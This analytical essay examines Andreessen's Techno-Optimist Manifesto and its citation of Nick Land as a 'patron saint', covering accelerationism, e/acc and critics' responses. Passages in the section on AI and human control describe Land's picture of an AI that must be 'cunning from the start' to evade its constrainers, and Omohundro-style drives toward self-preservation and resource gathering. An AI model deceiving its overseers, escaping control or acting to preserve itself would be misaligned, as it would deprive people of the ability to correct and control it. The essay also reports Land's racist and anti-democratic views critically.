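# Nick Land as a "patron saint" in Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto

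## What does the manifesto say about Nick Land, and who are the two men?

"The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" is an essay that the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published on 16 October 2023. Andreessen argues that technology and free markets are responsible for nearly everything good in modern life, and that people who want to slow them down do harm. He mentions the English philosopher Nick Land twice, first crediting him with the phrase "the techno-capital machine" and then, at the end, listing him among 56 "patron saints" of techno-optimism. Land is an odd choice because he opposes democracy and has written since the 1990s about capitalism and machine intelligence leaving human beings behind. People have disagreed since the essay came out about what it means for a leading Silicon Valley investor to recommend him.

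### The two men

Andreessen made his name with web browsers. In 1993 he co-created Mosaic, one of the first, and he then co-founded Netscape, which AOL later bought for $4.2 billion, according to *Marc Andreessen*, his official biography from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He and Ben Horowitz started the firm in 2009. Fortune's short profile, also titled *Marc Andreessen*, says the firm manages $44 billion and has backed companies including Airbnb, Facebook, Stripe and GitHub. Andreessen also sits on the board of Meta. He has written essays on and off as well. "Why Software Is Eating the World" (2011) was about software companies taking over large parts of the economy, and "It's Time to Build" (2020) called for new investment in American infrastructure. In "Why AI Will Save the World" (June 2023), he accused critics of unregulated AI of stirring up a moral panic. The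 manifesto followed four months later, and "It's time to build" is its last line before the list of patron saints.

Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick from 1987 to 1998. He and Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU) there, a loose group of academics and students who mixed French philosophy with science fiction, cybernetics and dance music. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) says his central project has been the relationship between capitalism and artificial intelligence, and how the resulting speed-up of "inhuman processes" limits human agency. The New World quotes his best-known sentence, from 1994: "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future."

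Land later moved to Shanghai, and in the early 2010s he found a new following among the bloggers of neoreaction, an anti-democratic and anti-egalitarian current of the online right. e-flux's *On the Unhappy Consciousness of Neoreactionaries* names Land and the American programmer Curtis Yarvin, who wrote as Mencius Moldbug, as its two main representatives. Land's long 2012 online essay gave the current some philosophical grounding and its other name, the Dark Enlightenment. According to Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*, Land holds that politics since the Enlightenment has steadily moved resources from productive people to unproductive ones and will eventually ruin itself. He welcomes this because he expects technology to develop unchecked once democracy is gone. Spike Art Magazine describes his preferred regime as rule by technology itself, rather than just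 by technical experts.

### What "accelerationism" has meant

Palladium notes that many people call Land "the father of accelerationism", though the term came later than his work. Benjamin Noys, a British critic of accelerationism, introduced the term in his 2010 book *The Persistence of the Negative*, and he meant it "in a critical vein", according to *A Marxist heresy?*. Noys was referring to French thinkers of the 1970s, including Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who had suggested that more capitalism might be the way past it.

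Others then took up the label as a programme. On the left, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams wanted to take over the technology capitalism had built, including automation, and use it to get beyond a stagnant capitalism. Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, looks back on a movement that hoped "to punch through to a postcapitalist future". Land's version has no such goal and gives people hardly any role in bringing about change. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), he wrote that thinking takes time and that time is running out. "Doing anything, at this point, would take too long," he added, so that events "increasingly just happen".

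The meaning of "accelerationism" has since split again. Far-right extremists use the word for violence they hope will speed up social collapse, and in August 2024 the head of Australia's security agency named "accelerationists" among the country's terrorist threats. In *The No-Human Future*, Vincent thinks that both these extremists and a second group, who expect new technologies to bring humanity close to paradise, misunderstand accelerationism. Andreessen belongs to the second group.

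That group mainly identifies with effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement whose supporters want AI and other technology developed as fast as possible and with few restrictions. It began on Twitter, where a pseudonymous user called Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022 to a mixture of approval and bafflement, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Jezos was not publicly identified until December 2023, as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and former Google engineer. The name is a play on effective altruism, a charitable movement in which many people worry about existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that it destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future.

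Jezos and bayeslord (2022), the latter also a pseudonymous account, set out the theory two months after the tweet in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from physics, arguing that the universe favours arrangements of matter that get better at capturing energy. Life is one such arrangement, and intelligence is a faster way of doing the same thing. In their view, companies and states are larger organisms made of many intelligent agents, and capitalism shifts resources towards whichever of them are most useful to civilisation. They therefore consider capitalism itself "a form of intelligence". They argue that heavy regulation reduces the variety this process depends on, so they want capitalism left to adapt by itself, towards an end point they call the "technocapital singularity".

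A footnote to the claim about capitalism adds that viewing it this way "was also something that Nick Land would emphasize" in his founding text for accelerationism. Jezos and bayeslord had just derived the idea themselves from thermodynamics and evolution, so the "also" probably means that Land had arrived at the same idea. Still, the two accounts, which Andreessen would later list as patron saints, pointed their readers to Land fifteen months before he did.

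Andreessen knew these people's ideas firsthand. In early 2023 he joined Jezos, bayeslord and others for a live audio conversation on Twitter, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023) ("pmarca" is Andreessen's username). Jezos recalled that effective altruism had been popular and that "we decided to troll them a bit". Andreessen called himself "an un-ironic accelerationist". He said that most accelerationists of the left or right want to speed things up to break something, whereas he wanted more speed because the trouble since the 1970s had been stagnation. He thought that without enough growth, politics turns into a fight over a fixed stock of goods. When he asked whether that made him e/acc, Jezos replied, "Nailed it."

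Jezos and another speaker also used the phrase "techno-capital machine" more than once in that conversation, without explaining it. So the phrase was already familiar to people around Andreessen some seven months before he credited it to Land. He may have taken it from reading Land, or he may have picked up both the phrase and the attribution from the e/acc founders, and the manifesto's wording is consistent with either.

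### The manifesto

Fortune (2023) counted 5,200 words, 15 parts and 113 uses of "We believe" in the manifesto. Most paragraphs are a sentence or two long, and the whole reads like a creed. It opens with "Lies" (such as that technology takes jobs or wrecks the environment) and "Truth", then covers technology, markets, intelligence, energy and abundance. Andreessen next turns to character and values, in parts with titles such as "Becoming Technological Supermen". In "The Enemy", he lists "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the names for what he calls a campaign of demoralisation. A short part on the future comes before the patron saints.

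The main claim of *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) is that "everything good is downstream of growth". Andreessen writes that growth has only three sources: population, natural resources and technology. He argues that only technology can be a source of growth forever, because populations in developed countries are shrinking and the use of natural resources runs into physical and political limits. He considers markets the best way to organise a technological economy, because prices carry information that no central planner could collect and sellers who fail their customers have to change or leave.

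Andreessen has continued to promote the essay. On 1 January 2026, a16z reissued its 2023 podcast episode about it, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*. The essay is also available as a paperback, the first title from Network Press. Passage Publishing, which published *Xenosystems*, a collection of Land's blog writing, in 2024, sells the paperback on its website for $24.95. This shared bookseller is some evidence about the two men's readers in 2025, but little evidence of what Andreessen had read in 2023.

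### The two mentions of Land

Land's name first appears in the opening sentence of the fifth part, "The Techno-Capital Machine". If you put technology and markets together, Andreessen writes, you get "what Nick Land has termed the techno-capital machine", which he then describes as an engine of endless growth and abundance. He quotes nothing by Land and names no book or essay. The explanation that follows is ordinary market economics. Specialisation increases trade, prices fall, people have money left over for other things, and entrepreneurs hire workers to supply those. Andreessen uses the phrase six more times without mentioning Land again, once to say that the machine "works for us". (Land's own word, technocapital, is a name for something that escapes human control.)

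The line "We believe in accelerationism" appears four paragraphs below Land's name. The manifesto connects the term to Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, though a reader who knows Land's reputation could easily take the line as a declaration of allegiance to Land. The paragraph just before it is about Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns, according to which technological advances feed on themselves and so speed up further advance. Andreessen then defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", and says its purpose is to make sure that Kurzweil's law comes true. The definition is slightly strange, since a law of technology should not need people to enforce it. But it does make acceleration something that people decide to do for their own benefit, whereas in Land's 2017 account there is no longer time to decide anything.

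The second mention is in the closing list, under the heading "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism". In Catholic tradition a patron saint is a holy person who watches over a particular trade, place or group, and the title suits an essay written as a creed. In practice it is a reading list, which Andreessen offers "in lieu of detailed endnotes and citations". He tells readers that if they read the work of these people, they too will become techno-optimists, but he does not say which works he means or what he took from each person. The list is alphabetical by first name, with Twitter accounts at the top, so Land's position at forty-third does not indicate his importance.

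Free-market economists are the largest group of saints, and include Adam Smith, Friedrich Hayek, Ludwig von Mises and Milton Friedman. The list also includes Brad DeLong, a liberal who served in Bill Clinton's Treasury, along with scientists and inventors (Ada Lovelace, John von Neumann, Richard Feynman), Andy Warhol and Friedrich Nietzsche. Another saint is Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian poet who founded Futurism in 1909 and co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto ten years later. In the body of the essay, Andreessen adapts a passage by Marinetti in praise of struggle, which he attributes to "a manifesto of a different time and place", and replaces "poetry" with "technology". The newest saints are @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord. John Galt, the fictional hero of Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, is listed, but Rand is not.

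Nobody could agree with all of these people, so listing someone, whether Land or DeLong, can't mean that Andreessen endorses everything that person wrote. Unlike most of the others, though, Land is also mentioned earlier in the essay. Of the 56 names, 37 appear only in the list. The other 19 appear earlier too, about half of them for a quotation or a single observation, such as Smith on the butcher and the baker or Warhol on Coca-Cola.

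That leaves roughly ten whom Andreessen credits with a concept. He credits Hayek with the knowledge problem, David Ricardo with comparative advantage, James Carse with infinite games, and Kurzweil with his law. Buckminster Fuller is credited with "ephemeralization" (doing more and more with less), Julian Simon with the idea of people as "the ultimate resource", and Thomas Sowell with the "Constrained Vision", which takes people as they are. "Slouching toward Utopia" comes from DeLong and the Last Man from Nietzsche. Land is the tenth, and only his phrase is also the title of a part of the manifesto.

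## Does Andreessen's "techno-capital machine" mean what Land meant?

Andreessen's "techno-capital machine" only partly matches what Land meant. Both describe a loop in which markets fund new technology and new technology enlarges markets. Andreessen sees people as the loop's customers, while Land sees them as raw material that it will eventually do without. The disagreement matters most for artificial intelligence, which Land expects to escape human control.

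### Land's argument

Land's *Meltdown*, a short 1994 text in the style of cyberpunk fiction, begins the story in the Renaissance, when rational calculation and ocean navigation combined with trade, and more and more things became goods with a price. Commerce and technology then sped each other up. For example, a merchant with better ships and bookkeeping earned more and could spend the profit on even better ships. Land calls the outcome a "technocapital singularity". A singularity is a point at which change accelerates out of control and the old rules stop applying.

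Land dates the acceleration with a series of years that starts 1500, 1756, 1884 and ends 2008, 2010, 2011. Each gap is half the one before, shrinking from 256 years to one, so the dates seem to come from arithmetic more than from history. If the halving continued, the series would reach its limit in 2012. Land's general idea that change speeds up further change is close to Kurzweil's, which helps explain why both men appear in the same part of the manifesto.

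The first part of Land's account that is bad for human beings is what he says about wages and profits. Firms count human work as a cost, and he treats technology as a substitute for it, so competition pushes them to replace people wherever a machine is cheaper. Owners are not in charge either, because they profit "only by conforming to the axiomatic of neutral profit maximization", and spending on their own pleasures becomes secondary. Land concludes that capital has human features only "as a symptom of underdevelopment", and he describes man as "a problem, drag".

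The philosopher Vincent Lê put much the same argument to Land in *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*. Lê argued that competition forces producers to put most of their profits into better means of production, because those who spend the money on themselves fall behind. Prices and profits then show which improvements worked. Tools and factories started out as means to human ends, but under this pressure improving them becomes the end. Land replied that he agreed with a great deal of this "to a massive extent". Tyler's *The Future Takes Care of Itself* likewise interprets Land's capitalism as a process that increasingly treats people "as instruments of its own expansion".

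Land finally identifies this process with AI. In "Machinic Desire" (1993), he wrote that capitalism looks like a chapter of human history but is really "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space". The quotation site Quotewise reproduces the full sentence, which adds that the invader must assemble itself "entirely from its enemy's resources". The enemy is presumably humanity, and the resources are human work, money and ingenuity.

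How literally to take the time travel is unclear, but Land hasn't dropped the idea. In his conversation with Lê, he described capitalism as having captured the future already and now "flowing back to us" from there. In a more sober version of the argument, which doesn't need time travel, markets reward whatever makes production cleverer, so they have been building machine intelligence for centuries, although nobody intended it. According to The Dangerous Maybe's *Capitalism Is Artificial Intelligence*, Land's basic thesis is roughly that capitalism is the process through which artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, becomes real.

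### What Andreessen keeps and what he changes

Andreessen keeps more of Land's meaning than most of his critics acknowledge. He calls the market economy "a discovery machine, a form of intelligence". This is close to Land's view, and both may draw on Hayek. Land told Lê that, for general outlook, "Hayek is the guy". Andreessen also describes smart people as "recruited into the techno-capital machine" and entrepreneurs as "deploying unlimited numbers of people and machines", and either phrase could be Land's if read out of context.

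Andreessen and Land disagree about who the machine should benefit. Andreessen's loop always runs through human buyers, whose wants are endless and whose money buys more as prices fall. He writes that the machine "serves us". He thinks profits and a welfare state go together, because markets create the wealth that "pays for everything else we want as a society". For Andreessen, funding those other things is a large part of the machine's purpose. Land objects to it. He complained to Lê that people treat capitalism as "a goose that lays the golden eggs" and spend the eggs on other projects, when they could put the output back into the machine "to do more capitalism".

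They also disagree about whether people control the machine. Andreessen writes that people "will always be the masters of technology, not mastered by technology". In a part called "The Meaning of Life", however, he accepts as "undoubtedly true" the criticism that technology removes choice because machines make decisions for us. He thinks the freedom that comes with material abundance more than makes up for this. That is a reason to be content with the machine, but it doesn't show that anyone controls it.

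Land's position is less fatalistic than his reputation suggests. He told Lê that societies can hold capitalism back, and that China for a long time was "stupendously good at stopping capitalism happening". He thinks capitalism broke out in northern Italy because the city states couldn't agree on anything, so an engineer turned away by one city could sell a new weapon to its rival. When Lê suggested that politics can change the speed of the process but not where it leads, Land said Lê had it "exactly right". He told Sobchak in the interview *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’* that "You can't command the process, but you can move with it."

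Andreessen looks forward to a future with 50 billion people or more on Earth, and then to settling other planets. Near the end he quotes the physicist David Deutsch, another patron saint, who says we have a duty to be optimistic because "the future is open, not predetermined". Land's best-known sentence, that nothing human makes it out of the near-future, comes from "Meltdown" and flatly contradicts Deutsch. Andreessen isn't wholly consistent about the future being open, though, because he also believes that the techno-capital machine "never ends, but instead spirals continuously upward".

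When Sobchak asked Land whether he was optimistic or pessimistic about the future, he answered that these are "emotional categories that don't apply here". He also said that the present acceleration "isn't progress" and called it "a kind of entropy with speed attached". Andreessen, by contrast, writes "We believe growth is progress" in the manifesto that names Land a patron saint of techno-optimism.

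### Did Andreessen misread him?

Land probably never used the phrase "techno-capital machine". In "Meltdown" he writes of the technocapital singularity and of "machine runaway", but the full phrase isn't there, and in the conversation with Lê he says "the capitalist machine". He has written a great deal, some of it on blogs and social media, so he may have used the phrase somewhere. If Andreessen picked it up from the e/acc founders, his attribution to Land is secondhand.

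The journalist Max Read objected to the wording in an essay that Observational Epidemiology's *Following up on yesterday's post* (2023) quotes at length. He complained that Land's term was just "techno-capital" and asked whether Andreessen had "even bothered to read the stuff he's approvingly citing". Read's main charge is that Andreessen gets Land "exactly backwards". In his account, techno-capital is "our boss, not the other way around", a kind of alien intelligence that uses people for its own development and will then discard them. Read himself misquotes the famous sentence from "Meltdown" as "Nothing human survives the near future", so loose quotation is not very good evidence that someone hasn't read Land. His charge about the meaning is much stronger, and the passages above support it.

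City Journal's *Was Nietzsche a Techno-Optimist* agrees with many of Andreessen's points about technology but reaches the same verdict, that he "completely inverts Land's philosophy". On its reading, Land sees humanity as "a mere bootloader" for its digital successors (the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system). Unlike Read, the reviewer takes "techno-capital machine" to be Land's own term, and suspects that Andreessen knew he was inverting Land's ideas.

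Mattie Colquhoun, who writes about accelerationism, makes a different complaint in Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), dismissing e/acc as "nothing more than a rebranding of neoliberalist market optimism" for the age of AI. The post introduces a discussion of the manifesto with the hosts of a philosophy podcast, Acid Horizon's *Effective Accelerationism*, whose full title continues "Nick Land for Tech Bros". If Colquhoun is right, the manifesto hardly contains enough of Land's thought to misread it. The criticism seems fair to the passage about falling prices, but less so to the idea that markets are a form of intelligence.

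The City Journal reviewer suspected that Andreessen knew roughly what Land thinks, kept the loop and rejected the ending. This is the best starting point for a defence of Andreessen, and it has some support. In the Twitter conversation in early 2023, he had already distinguished himself from accelerationists who want to speed things up in order to break something. He also writes in the manifesto that the machine "is not anti-human", an odd denial that makes good sense as a reply to Land, though it could equally be aimed at the critics from the opening part, who say that technology "impairs our humanity". Two years later, in *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*, an episode of Ellis's podcast Hermitix, Andreessen and Ellis (2025) discussed accelerationism and the roots of e/acc in thermodynamics. The episode shows a lasting interest, but it is too late to show what Andreessen had read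 in 2023.

The wording of the manifesto counts against the defence. In the same sentence that credits Land with the phrase, Andreessen calls the machine "the engine of perpetual material creation, growth, and abundance". A reader who didn't know Land's work would think that was Land's opinion too. Andreessen knew how to signal a change, because he introduces his altered passage from Marinetti with the words "To paraphrase", but he gives no such signal with Land. Andreessen most likely knew Land's reputation, wanted the concept, and left readers to think that the two of them agree, so it would be too generous to call this an open disagreement.

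For his revision to work, Andreessen needs a reason why the loop would keep passing through people once machines can do their jobs, and he finds one in comparative advantage. Even someone who is best at everything will buy most things from others, because time spent on one task can't be spent on another. In a free market, he writes, this "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". This responds to Land's point about wages, but less strongly than Andreessen suggests, because comparative advantage gives people something to trade without settling what they get for it. Suppose a machine can do everything a worker does for a dollar an hour, and firms can build as many as they like. No firm will then pay the worker much more than a dollar an hour. Andreessen could reply that prices will collapse too, since he expects physical goods to become "as cheap as pencils". That might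 be enough, but only if the cost of living fell faster than wages. He doesn't consider whether it would, because he assumes wages will rise.

Land may not mind the misreading. Sobchak's article mentions the list of patron saints but doesn't quote him on it, and he doesn't bring up the manifesto or e/acc in the second part of his conversation with Lê. He does talk there about a communist who posts as Jehu and wants to speed up capitalism, believing it will abolish work and give everyone free time. Land has "lots of theoretical quibbles" with this, but says that if Jehu's recommendations are accelerationist, "then I'm your brother", even though the two expect different outcomes. By that standard, he would accept Andreessen too. He is just as relaxed about his own sources, and says of Deleuze and Guattari, "I don't really care what they wanted."

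### AI and human control

Many people who fear AI rely on the orthogonality thesis. Jessica Taylor, who has reviewed Land's blog writing, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version from his book *Superintelligence*: "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A machine could be far more intelligent than any human and still have making paperclips as its only goal. Intelligence alone wouldn't give it human values, so somebody would have to build them in.

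Land denies this. Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, quotes his blog post "Against Orthogonality", in which Land rejects the claim that "values are transcendent in relation to intelligence", meaning that they come to it from outside. He starts from a point his opponents accept, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that almost any goal gives a machine reason to protect itself, gather resources and become more efficient. Bostrom's side regards these drives as means to some further goal, but Land thinks they are the only real goals. He argues that nature has never produced a final value except by exaggerating something that was useful first. In his view, the most general drive is to improve one's own intelligence, and a machine that did this single-mindedly would outcompete one whose makers had tied it to human purposes.

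Land denies orthogonality, but he expects the values that win to have no special place for human beings. Others who deny it often hope that a very intelligent machine would also be wise, and therefore kind.

Land's argument has a gap, however. Bostrom's side already agrees that most machines would seek resources, and only adds that they could do so in pursuit of almost any goal. A machine that wanted to make paperclips would have good reason to keep that goal as it became more intelligent, since changing it would mean fewer paperclips. Land's argument relies on competition to eliminate such machines, but there might not be much competition if one machine got far enough ahead. Taylor also came to think that orthogonality is "a bad metaphor", and credits Land with inspiring many of her thoughts, but she presents her view as her own.

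Land's forecast about control is close to that of people who fear AI. In "Meltdown", he imagines AI emerging as a slave, constrained by built-in rules like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, with "Turing cops" ready to deal with it if it gets free. It therefore "has to be cunning from the start". In 1994, he thought that expert systems, which follow rules written by programmers, would stay under control. He expected the danger to come from the unpredictable behaviour of "connectionist" AI, or neural networks, which is the technology behind today's leading AI systems.

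Unlike the worriers, Land doesn't want to prevent any of this. The City Journal reviewer notes that he "doesn't exactly disagree with their prognosis" but is indifferent to the end of human civilisation. In conversation with Land, Lê proposed that politics has been an AI safety project all along, in which capitalism is the artificial intelligence, social democracy and fascism try to regulate it, and communism tries to shut it down. Land agreed that AI safety and anti-capitalism are "at least strongly analogous, if not exactly the same thing".

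Andreessen shares Land's dislike of restraints on AI but can't use his reasons, which assume that machines will escape human control. Andreessen writes that "All the machines work for us," but the manifesto gives no argument that this would stay true of machines more intelligent than people. He might argue that code has no aims of its own, since he explained in his conversation with Ellis why he thinks AI is best understood as code. But Land's argument doesn't require machines to have aims at the outset. He expects competition to favour whichever ones act to preserve and improve themselves.

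## What did journalists and critics conclude from the citation?

Several critics concluded from the citation that Andreessen sympathised with anti-democratic thought, since Land is one of its best-known living advocates. Others attacked the manifesto in late 2023 without mentioning Land. The manifesto's text partly supports the critics' conclusion, but it is clearer evidence that Andreessen tolerated Land's politics than that he shared them. By 2025 journalists were also using the citation as proof of Land's importance.

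### The first reactions

One of the harshest responses, Munger (2023), *Accelerationism is Terrorism*, appeared within a day on the academic group blog Crooked Timber. Munger wrote that Land considers capitalism and humanity incompatible and still chooses capitalism, though a footnote concedes that Land thinks there is no choice to make. The charge of terrorism draws on the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who thought people have a "right to continuity". Munger argues that change at the speed accelerationists want would violate that right. The charge does not refer to political violence, and another footnote says that e/acc supporters are not white supremacists.

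Munger also claims that Andreessen "specifically and repeatedly endorses the philosophy of Nick Land", which is an exaggeration. Andreessen names Land twice in the manifesto, once to credit him with the phrase "techno-capital machine" and once in a list, and neither mention refers to anything Land has argued. "Repeatedly" would be fairer if Munger were counting the six other uses of the phrase, but Andreessen describes a machine that serves people, which is not Land's philosophy. Munger may have had other statements in mind, because the same passage discusses a podcast interview with Andreessen, but the post quotes nothing from the interview about Land.

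The post also weakens its own charge. Munger calls the closing list "simply a clout bomb" and says Andreessen chooses words for their effect, not because he believes they mean anything. If that is right, Land's name on the list is weak evidence of what Andreessen believes. Munger's explanation of the manifesto, which he calls "super boring", doesn't depend on Land. He says a venture capital firm has invested in AI, doesn't want regulation, and is worried about losing clever students to effective altruism.

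Vice's *Major Tech Investor Calls Architect of Fascism a ‘Saint’ in Unhinged Manifesto* gave the list more weight. It identified Land as a champion of the Dark Enlightenment and Marinetti as an architect of Italian fascism. The article is right about both men, but it confuses ideas circulating in the tech industry, which is a serious flaw in an article about Andreessen's intellectual associations. It treats effective altruism as a counterpart of effective accelerationism (e/acc) and blames accelerationists for a public letter warning of an AI apocalypse, although e/acc began by mocking people who gave such warnings.

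Max Read, whose essay Observational Epidemiology quotes, thought Andreessen had misread Land, but he also offered a commercial explanation for the manifesto: a16z competes for start-ups, and this kind of essay appeals to the young right-wingers who tend to run defence and surveillance companies. Read didn't apply this explanation to Land's name, but it could also explain the citation. Some of those founders would recognise the name and like seeing it, whether or not Andreessen agreed with Land about anything.

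Other reviewers did not base their assessments on Land. Meyer's Fortune article, *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (2023), quoted Andreessen on "techno-capital" without mentioning where he got the term. Meyer wants the abundance that Andreessen promises, but sees risk management and tech ethics as ways for a society to decide how to reach it. A second Fortune piece (2023) found the manifesto "less notable for its substance than for its style", and 404 Media objected to the claim that slowing AI down amounts to murder. Without relying on the choice of patron saints, Elizabeth Spiers called the essay "rambling and often contradictory" in The New York Times, and the headline on Adam Lashinsky's Washington Post column called it "a self-serving cry for help".

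The political scientist Henry Farrell (2023) took the religious language seriously, describing the manifesto in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet* as an "apostolic credo" for a religion of progress. The post discusses Hayek but doesn't mention Land. Hayek had attacked the followers of Henri de Saint-Simon, a French social theorist, for making a faith out of engineering and using it to justify an elite that would remake society. Farrell finds much the same faith in Andreessen, except that it relies on markets instead of the state.

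If Farrell is right, Hayek is an awkward patron saint too, and the poor fit between Land and the manifesto looks less unusual. Andreessen seems to have chosen people for the parts of their work he liked. Farrell also accuses Andreessen of treating anyone who opposes "a tiny self-elected elite" as an enemy of progress. This complaint is about democracy and is based on what Andreessen wrote about his opponents, not on his list of patron saints.

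### Support for the manifesto

Tobias Lütke, a co-founder of the e-commerce company Shopify, praised the manifesto, as did Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the investor Steven Sinofsky. The economics blogger Noah Smith endorsed it with a couple of disagreements in Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, welcoming its "extropian enthusiasm" as a cure for the gloom of the 2010s. The extropians were a Californian movement of the late 1980s and 1990s whose members hoped technology would overcome human limits, including death. They are more natural forerunners of Andreessen than Land is. Jules Evans (2025), who has written about Land's influence on the tech right, calls Land's accelerationism "a nihilist version" of the same movement.

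In his 2024 book *On the Edge*, the statistician Nate Silver counts about 108 statements in the manifesto and agrees with 84 per cent of them. He thought that many of the rest were exaggerations, and he objected to accelerationism where AI might pose an existential risk. The percentage probably overstates his agreement with Andreessen, since it counts "We believe in the truth" the same as "We believe in accelerationism". Still, it shows that a reader can accept most of the manifesto without holding views close to Land's.

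### The political charge

Critics who infer from the citation that Andreessen sympathizes with anti-democratic thought have plenty of evidence that Land holds such views. According to Vice's *Sunset on the Dark Enlightenment*, Land told a San Francisco audience as recently as February 2026 that Yarvin's model of government, in which the state is a corporation owned by its shareholders, is "completely unsurpassed". He added that he would love to see the world broken up into "a patchwork of microstates".

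Land's views on race are uglier. He has predicted a "hyper-racism" in which, as Vice summarises it, intelligent elites pull ahead and leave "genetic refuse" behind. Evans calls this "racist eugenics in space". Matthew d'Ancona reports in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* that Land rejects the whole postwar ethical order because he thinks ethnic groups differ in their average traits.

Land's place in neoreaction was publicly known by 2023. Years earlier, The Awl's *The Darkness Before the Right* had called him the movement's other pole, alongside Yarvin, and "in many ways more interesting". Andreessen still told readers to read Land, without any warning, and promised that doing so would make them techno-optimists. Land's politics probably didn't bother him much.

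Critics go further when they suggest that Andreessen shares those politics, but the manifesto contains evidence against this. Andreessen names authoritarianism among his enemies and writes that technologically strong liberal democracies "safeguard liberty and peace" while weak ones lose to autocratic rivals. He wants America and its allies to be strong, whereas Land would rather see large states break apart.

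The two men disagree even more about universalism, the idea that the same principles hold for everyone. Andreessen writes, "We believe technology is universalist," and explains that it doesn't discriminate by race, religion or sex. In a debate with the Russian nationalist Aleksandr Dugin that d'Ancona quotes, Land called modern liberalism "a globalist, universalist, moralistic monster".

Other passages are weaker evidence for the defence. Andreessen praises "enlightenment values", but a neoreactionary could accept the two he mentions, free discourse and challenging the authority of experts. He also praises liberal democracies mainly for their strength and says little about elections or legislatures.

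The word "liberal" doesn't separate him from Land either. Land told Sobchak that he worries about mass immigration "because I like liberalism". He means an English tradition of law, trust and decentralised power, not equality or majority rule, and he thinks that tradition can absorb only so many newcomers.

Land and Andreessen oppose some of the same things. Land and Yarvin use "the Cathedral" to mean the universities, media and bureaucracies that, in their view, run modern democracies and hold technology back. Andreessen lists bureaucracy, the ivory tower, speech control and decayed institutions among his enemies. But he makes a democrat's complaint about credentialed experts, that they are "unelected, and unaccountable". Yarvin wants an unelected chief executive with the powers of a monarch. Libertarians and populists have also attacked experts and bureaucrats for decades, so Andreessen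 needn't have got any of this from Land.

The rest of the list is mixed evidence about whether Andreessen is a neoreactionary. Besides DeLong, it includes Bertrand Russell, a socialist who campaigned for peace, and the economic historians Deirdre McCloskey, who credits modern wealth to liberal ideas about the dignity of ordinary people, and Joel Mokyr, who traces the Industrial Revolution to the Enlightenment. A neoreactionary would be unlikely to recommend Russell, McCloskey and Mokyr together.

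The list also includes Vilfredo Pareto and James Burnham, who both argued that a small elite rules every society, including democracies. That view is closer to Land's politics, though someone can believe it without approving of it. The list leaves out Yarvin, the founder of neoreaction, which suggests that Andreessen may not have meant to declare himself a neoreactionary. He may have omitted Yarvin out of caution, but then he would presumably have omitted Marinetti too.

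A critic could reply that Andreessen's praise for democracy proves nothing, because he would be unlikely to admit opposing it. Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy* (2026) argues that Thiel, Musk and Andreessen believe they have the superior judgement to see through conventional thought, and that society punishes people who try to cure the masses of their false idealism. The title refers to the political philosopher Leo Strauss, who held that many great writers hid their real teaching from most readers and left hints for careful ones. Land's name could be such a hint. But a critic who reads the manifesto this way takes the praise for Land as sincere and dismisses the praise for democracy, so nothing Andreessen could have written would count in his favour. The charge that he opposes democracy would need support from what he has done or said elsewhere.

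### The comparison with Marinetti

Part of the case against Andreessen is that his list of 56 names includes two dubious ones. A single one could be an oversight, but a second makes them look more like a preference. Vice pointed out that he could have picked other futurists, so calling this one a saint was "a choice".

Marinetti also influenced the manifesto's prose more than Land did, since Land supplied only a phrase. Andreessen's adaptation of the Marinetti passage keeps the "violent assault" and the demand that every masterpiece be aggressive. It appears in the section "Becoming Technological Supermen", where Andreessen also calls human beings "the apex predator" and says "We are not victims, we are conquerors".

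Even so, the borrowed passage is not strictly fascist. Marinetti published it a decade before the Fascist Manifesto, and in both his version and Andreessen's the violence is against unknown forces, not people. Futurism's taste for aggression did lead Marinetti into politics, and the party he founded merged with Mussolini's fascists. Andreessen doesn't mention any of this. Much as he does with Land, he takes Marinetti's excitement about technology and ignores his politics. Critics can reasonably call that careless, particularly in an essay that tells readers to study both men, but it is a smaller fault than agreeing with the two men's politics.

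### How the citation became Land's credential

Critics in 2023 had mentioned Land to explain Andreessen, but by late 2025 journalists were mentioning Andreessen to show why Land mattered. Sobchak, interviewing Land for The Spectator, introduces Andreessen in the second sentence as a White House adviser who lists Land as "a 'patron saint' of his thinking". This is a little stronger than the manifesto, which lists Land with 55 others as patron saints of techno-optimism. d'Ancona, in The New World, more carefully calls him "one of the 'patron saints'" and adds that Land would deny being an optimist. Both articles mention Andreessen's work for Trump, which makes the citation more newsworthy but adds no evidence of what he meant by it.

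These articles are useful mainly because they quote Land. The best example is d'Ancona's quotation from an interview with Land in the online magazine Compact. In October 2025, a guest on Tucker Carlson's podcast had called Land "huge in Silicon Valley" and claimed Land believes AI developers are building the demons of the Book of Revelation. Land told Compact that Carlson and his guest were wrong to imagine some "wacky, drug-fuelled thought" of his passing into Silicon Valley. He said the movement of ideas "is completely the other way" and "that stuff is coming back to us."

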